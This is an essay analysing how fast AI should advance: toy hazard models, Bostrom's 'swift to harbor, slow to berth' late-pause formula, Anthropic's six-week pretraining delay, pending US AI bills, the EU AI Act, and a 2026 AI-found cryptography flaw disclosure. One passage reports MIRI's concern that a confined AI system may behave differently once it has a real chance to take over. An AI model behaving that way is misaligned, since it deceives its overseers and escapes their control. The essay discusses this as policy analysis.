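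Starting with modest duties is also risky. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already under discussion, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation. His concern resembles Mansfield and Snyder's warning that a bad first step can create lasting obstacles to the next one. The draft also gives Carothers some support, because a company that says it wants regulation had written rules that critics considered too easy on it.

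Whether a weak first law blocks a stronger one probably depends on what else the law does, such as whether it overrides state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A law like that removes existing protections and makes it hard for states to experiment. A modest law avoids both problems if it lets states go further.

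### When is faster safer?

Slowing AI down gives institutions time to catch up, but it also lengthens the dangerous period. A short model, meant only as an illustration, shows why people who worry about the same dangers can disagree about speed. Nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Suppose AI has to cover a distance *D*, from today's capability to a settled, advanced stage, at a speed *v*, which takes *D*/*v* years. Each year carries some hazard, *a*, regardless of speed, for example from people misusing existing models. Moving faster adds hazard, for example because developers skip tests, and *b* determines how much.

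If the added hazard is proportional to speed, the yearly hazard is *a* + *bv*. Over the whole crossing it adds up to:

(*a* + *bv*) × *D*/*v* = *aD*/*v* + *bD*

Going faster shrinks *aD*/*v* and leaves *bD* unchanged, so faster is always safer. If the added hazard grows with the square of speed, the yearly hazard is *a* + *bv*², and the sum is:

*aD*/*v* + *bDv*

Now going faster shrinks one part and enlarges the other. The sum is lowest when the two parts are equal, at *v* = √(*a*/*b*). The table uses *D* = 10 and *a* = 1 percent, and sets *b* so that both versions give the same risk for a five-year crossing.

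| Length of the crossing | Total risk if harm is proportional to speed | Total risk if harm grows with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 22% | 19% |
| 10 years | 14% | 12% |
| 5 years | 10% | 10% |
| 2.5 years | 7% | 12% |
| 1 year | 6% | 23% |

In this model, slowing down reduces risk only if the harm from speed grows more than proportionally with speed. There are good reasons to expect this. Suppose a regulator can examine ten new models a year. If companies release 12, two go unexamined. If they release 24, 14 go unexamined, so doubling the pace means seven times as many unexamined models. Even then, slowing down helps only until the speed falls to √(*a*/*b*). Below that, the extra years add more risk than the extra care removes.

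The model also leaves out what people do with the extra time in a slower crossing. If safety research or government improves every year regardless of how fast AI advances, a slower crossing reduces even the harm that is proportional to speed. Suppose that in the first version *b* falls by about a tenth each year. The total hazard from speed is then 3.2 percent over a ten-year crossing and 4.8 percent over a one-year crossing. This 1.6-point reduction outweighs the hazard from nine more years of exposure only if *a* is below about 0.18 percent a year.

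### Where to slow down

The hazards *a* and *b* can change along the way, and the best speed at any point depends on their ratio there. If *a* quadruples in the middle, AI should go through the middle twice as fast, and if *b* quadruples, half as fast. So even if we know that the middle is the most dangerous part, we still need to know whether the danger there comes from spending time in it or from rushing.

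Kreps fears that rival states will misjudge each other during a long transition, and so in effect expects *a* to be high. Brundage fears that developers will cut corners, and so expects *b* to be high. A safety tax that peaks at intermediate capability would also raise *b*.

Amodei has moved towards slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and wants to slow down enough to get through it safely. He still thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

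The AI Futures Project would go further and have AI research pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research, moving as slowly as they could without losing the race.

The main disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a few extra months were enough to make AI safe, the United States could slow down alone and stay ahead. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. In that case the lead is far too short, and only an international agreement could provide the time.

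Some measures would reduce *a* and *b* before AI reaches the most dangerous stage. Hospitals can stock protective equipment, software companies can verify their code, and governments can set up hotlines before a crisis. These measures help at almost any speed of AI development, so people who disagree about speed can still support them. But they take time and work best against dangers already identified, so they can't completely replace a decision about speed.

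### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI exists, then being ready to pause before fully deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He bases this only on the interests of people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within decades if nothing changes. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years on average. On life expectancy alone, launching superintelligence would then be worthwhile if the risk of it killing everyone were below about 97 percent.

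People could also wait for safety research to lower the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

- *p* is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance.
- *m*₀ is a person's assumed yearly risk of death before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent.
- *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 percent.

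If the logarithm comes out negative, the best wait is zero. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 20 percent.

| Share of the AI risk that research removes each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

The longest waits make sense when research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting gains too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime, and if it is very fast, it soon finishes most of the work.

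Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate, and Bostrom's advice to pause late depends on this. He expects moderate progress until AGI exists, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters. He then expects weeks or months of rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. A month of delay after AGI exists would therefore improve safety much more than a month of delay now. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, and in some it is worth speeding up AI development beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

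How long to wait depends heavily on whose interests count. In Bostrom's model, the main reason not to wait is the 2.5 percent yearly risk of death that he assumes for people alive today. If the aim were only to prevent extinction, the reason would instead be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, today's existential hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. With that figure for *m*₀, zero for *m*₁ and research that removes 20 percent of the AI risk each year, the best wait rises from 3.2 years to 17. It would be about 7 years if the other dangers came to 1 percent a year, perhaps because AI just short of AGI had made the world less stable.

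Bostrom acknowledges this limit in a note posted with the paper, where he writes that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it for future work that might never get done. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice about the years before AGI better than his advice about the pause.

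A late pause also requires people to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks than is best for humanity. Better safety techniques could therefore lead them to launch sooner, offsetting some of the benefit.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because no government has to enforce it and it ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads are now only a few months long. A pause imposed by a government could last longer, but it could also push research into the military or never end. And if people decide that an early pause was pointless, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more.

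Developers could use safety tests to decide how long to wait, but perhaps not very precisely. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time. If the risk stayed at that level, the system would have a one in three chance of passing five independent tests, while a system with half the risk would pass all five about 59 percent of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but don't reliably distinguish a fairly dangerous one from a somewhat safer one.

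MIRI would doubt the expected burst of safety progress, because it thinks a confined system may behave differently once it has a real chance to take over. A pause before deployment would also leave the world's most powerful AI with a handful of people, which Davidson and his co-authors fear could lead to a coup.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage from Amodei's November essay quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. He considers six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

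The effect on AI progress is much smaller. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably apply most of what researchers learn to the AI model it starts in January.

A waiting period would do more. Amodei proposes that after a company develops a significantly more capable model, it should wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland gives these median estimates of the delay each rule would cause:

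| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The waiting period has a larger effect because each AI system speeds up work on the next, and the wait interrupts this every time. All these estimates come from one model and are very uncertain. The 60-to-90-day figures also rest on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement.

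The value of the six weeks depends less on the 2 to 3 day delay than on whether Anthropic uses them to make its weights much harder to steal. If it does, it gets the benefit of six weeks' work while hardly lengthening the dangerous period. If it doesn't, the delay achieves almost nothing. The estimate does show that stopping the most visible part of AI development can do little to slow AI down.

### Laws that start later

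By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

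| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

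The SAFE AI Act is the only one that deals directly with speed. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

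The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, quotes Maloy as saying that the bill leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Jacobs, a Democrat, calls the bill a floor rather than a ceiling.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the Act became law in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until July 2028. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than twentyfold in those 18 months. But the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once. So the government would get its strongest power well before it had evaluators inside the companies to tell it when to use that power.

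Mansfield and Snyder would probably want the evaluators first. Without them, the secretary might miss a real danger or stop a harmless model, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the executive can act long before the courts rule on its actions. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that such decisions aren't arbitrary or secretive. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. The emergency power seems worth having early, since a government that had to wait 18 months could do nothing about a dangerous model that appeared in the meantime. But the evaluators should follow much sooner than the draft allows.

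The executive branch is already moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. They also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively a formal version of the administration's current approach. Executive action can fill the gap before a law takes effect, but a later administration can quickly drop it.

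The European Union passed its main law, the AI Act, earlier and is applying it in stages. The Act came into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines in August 2026. Developers of models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

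This order gave companies and the Commission a year to learn how the duties worked before anyone could be fined, which is close to the gradual approach that Carothers favours. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to apply in August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, which is the problem Mansfield and Snyder would predict. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules to as late as December 2027 for most such uses, and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

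### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026, two companies and several governments had to decide in what order to reveal and repair a danger that AI had uncovered. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and can only be fixed by switching to a different kind of cryptography.

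The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Both are moving their own systems to newer "post-quantum" cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The public learned of the discovery on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, called for the same switch "as soon as possible", and that British officials confirmed the discovery was real but saw no immediate threat.

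The response was quick largely because a defence already existed. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. It was preparing for quantum computers, but the new methods rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses that AI found. If NIST had waited for proof of an urgent threat, the NSA would have had little to recommend. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the more general lesson as agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, because no algorithm is certain to last.

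Even so, new cryptography will protect future messages but not those that adversaries have already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption.

Keeping the methods secret gives people time to switch, but probably not much. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others could too. Suppose five other groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of doing so in the next six months. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 41 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In the speed model, this danger counts mostly toward *a*, because it would remain even if both companies slowed down.

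The secrecy also caused problems. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", while a statement from three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, since a flaw can endanger secrets that must be kept for decades without putting bank accounts at immediate risk, but few people could tell whether they were. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

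Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic-curve cryptography. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, so bitcoin owners don't know whether the mathematics behind those signatures is safe. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected.

The Rupture Brief objects that two AI companies, and the officials they consult, are becoming the only people who know where the internet's encryption is weak. This is somewhat overstated, since Cloudflare was briefed and British officials could confirm the discovery. But the concern is reasonable, because the companies and the government decided what everyone else would learn. Publishing the methods would have been worse, but it would be better to give an independent body, such as a court or a legislative committee, enough access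 to check that the secrecy protects the public and not only the companies.

This order of steps depended on having a replacement ready and on the companies choosing to report what they found, and neither is guaranteed next time. If a model discovered a much easier way to make a dangerous pathogen, its developer could tell the government first and withhold the method, but a vaccine might not be ready.
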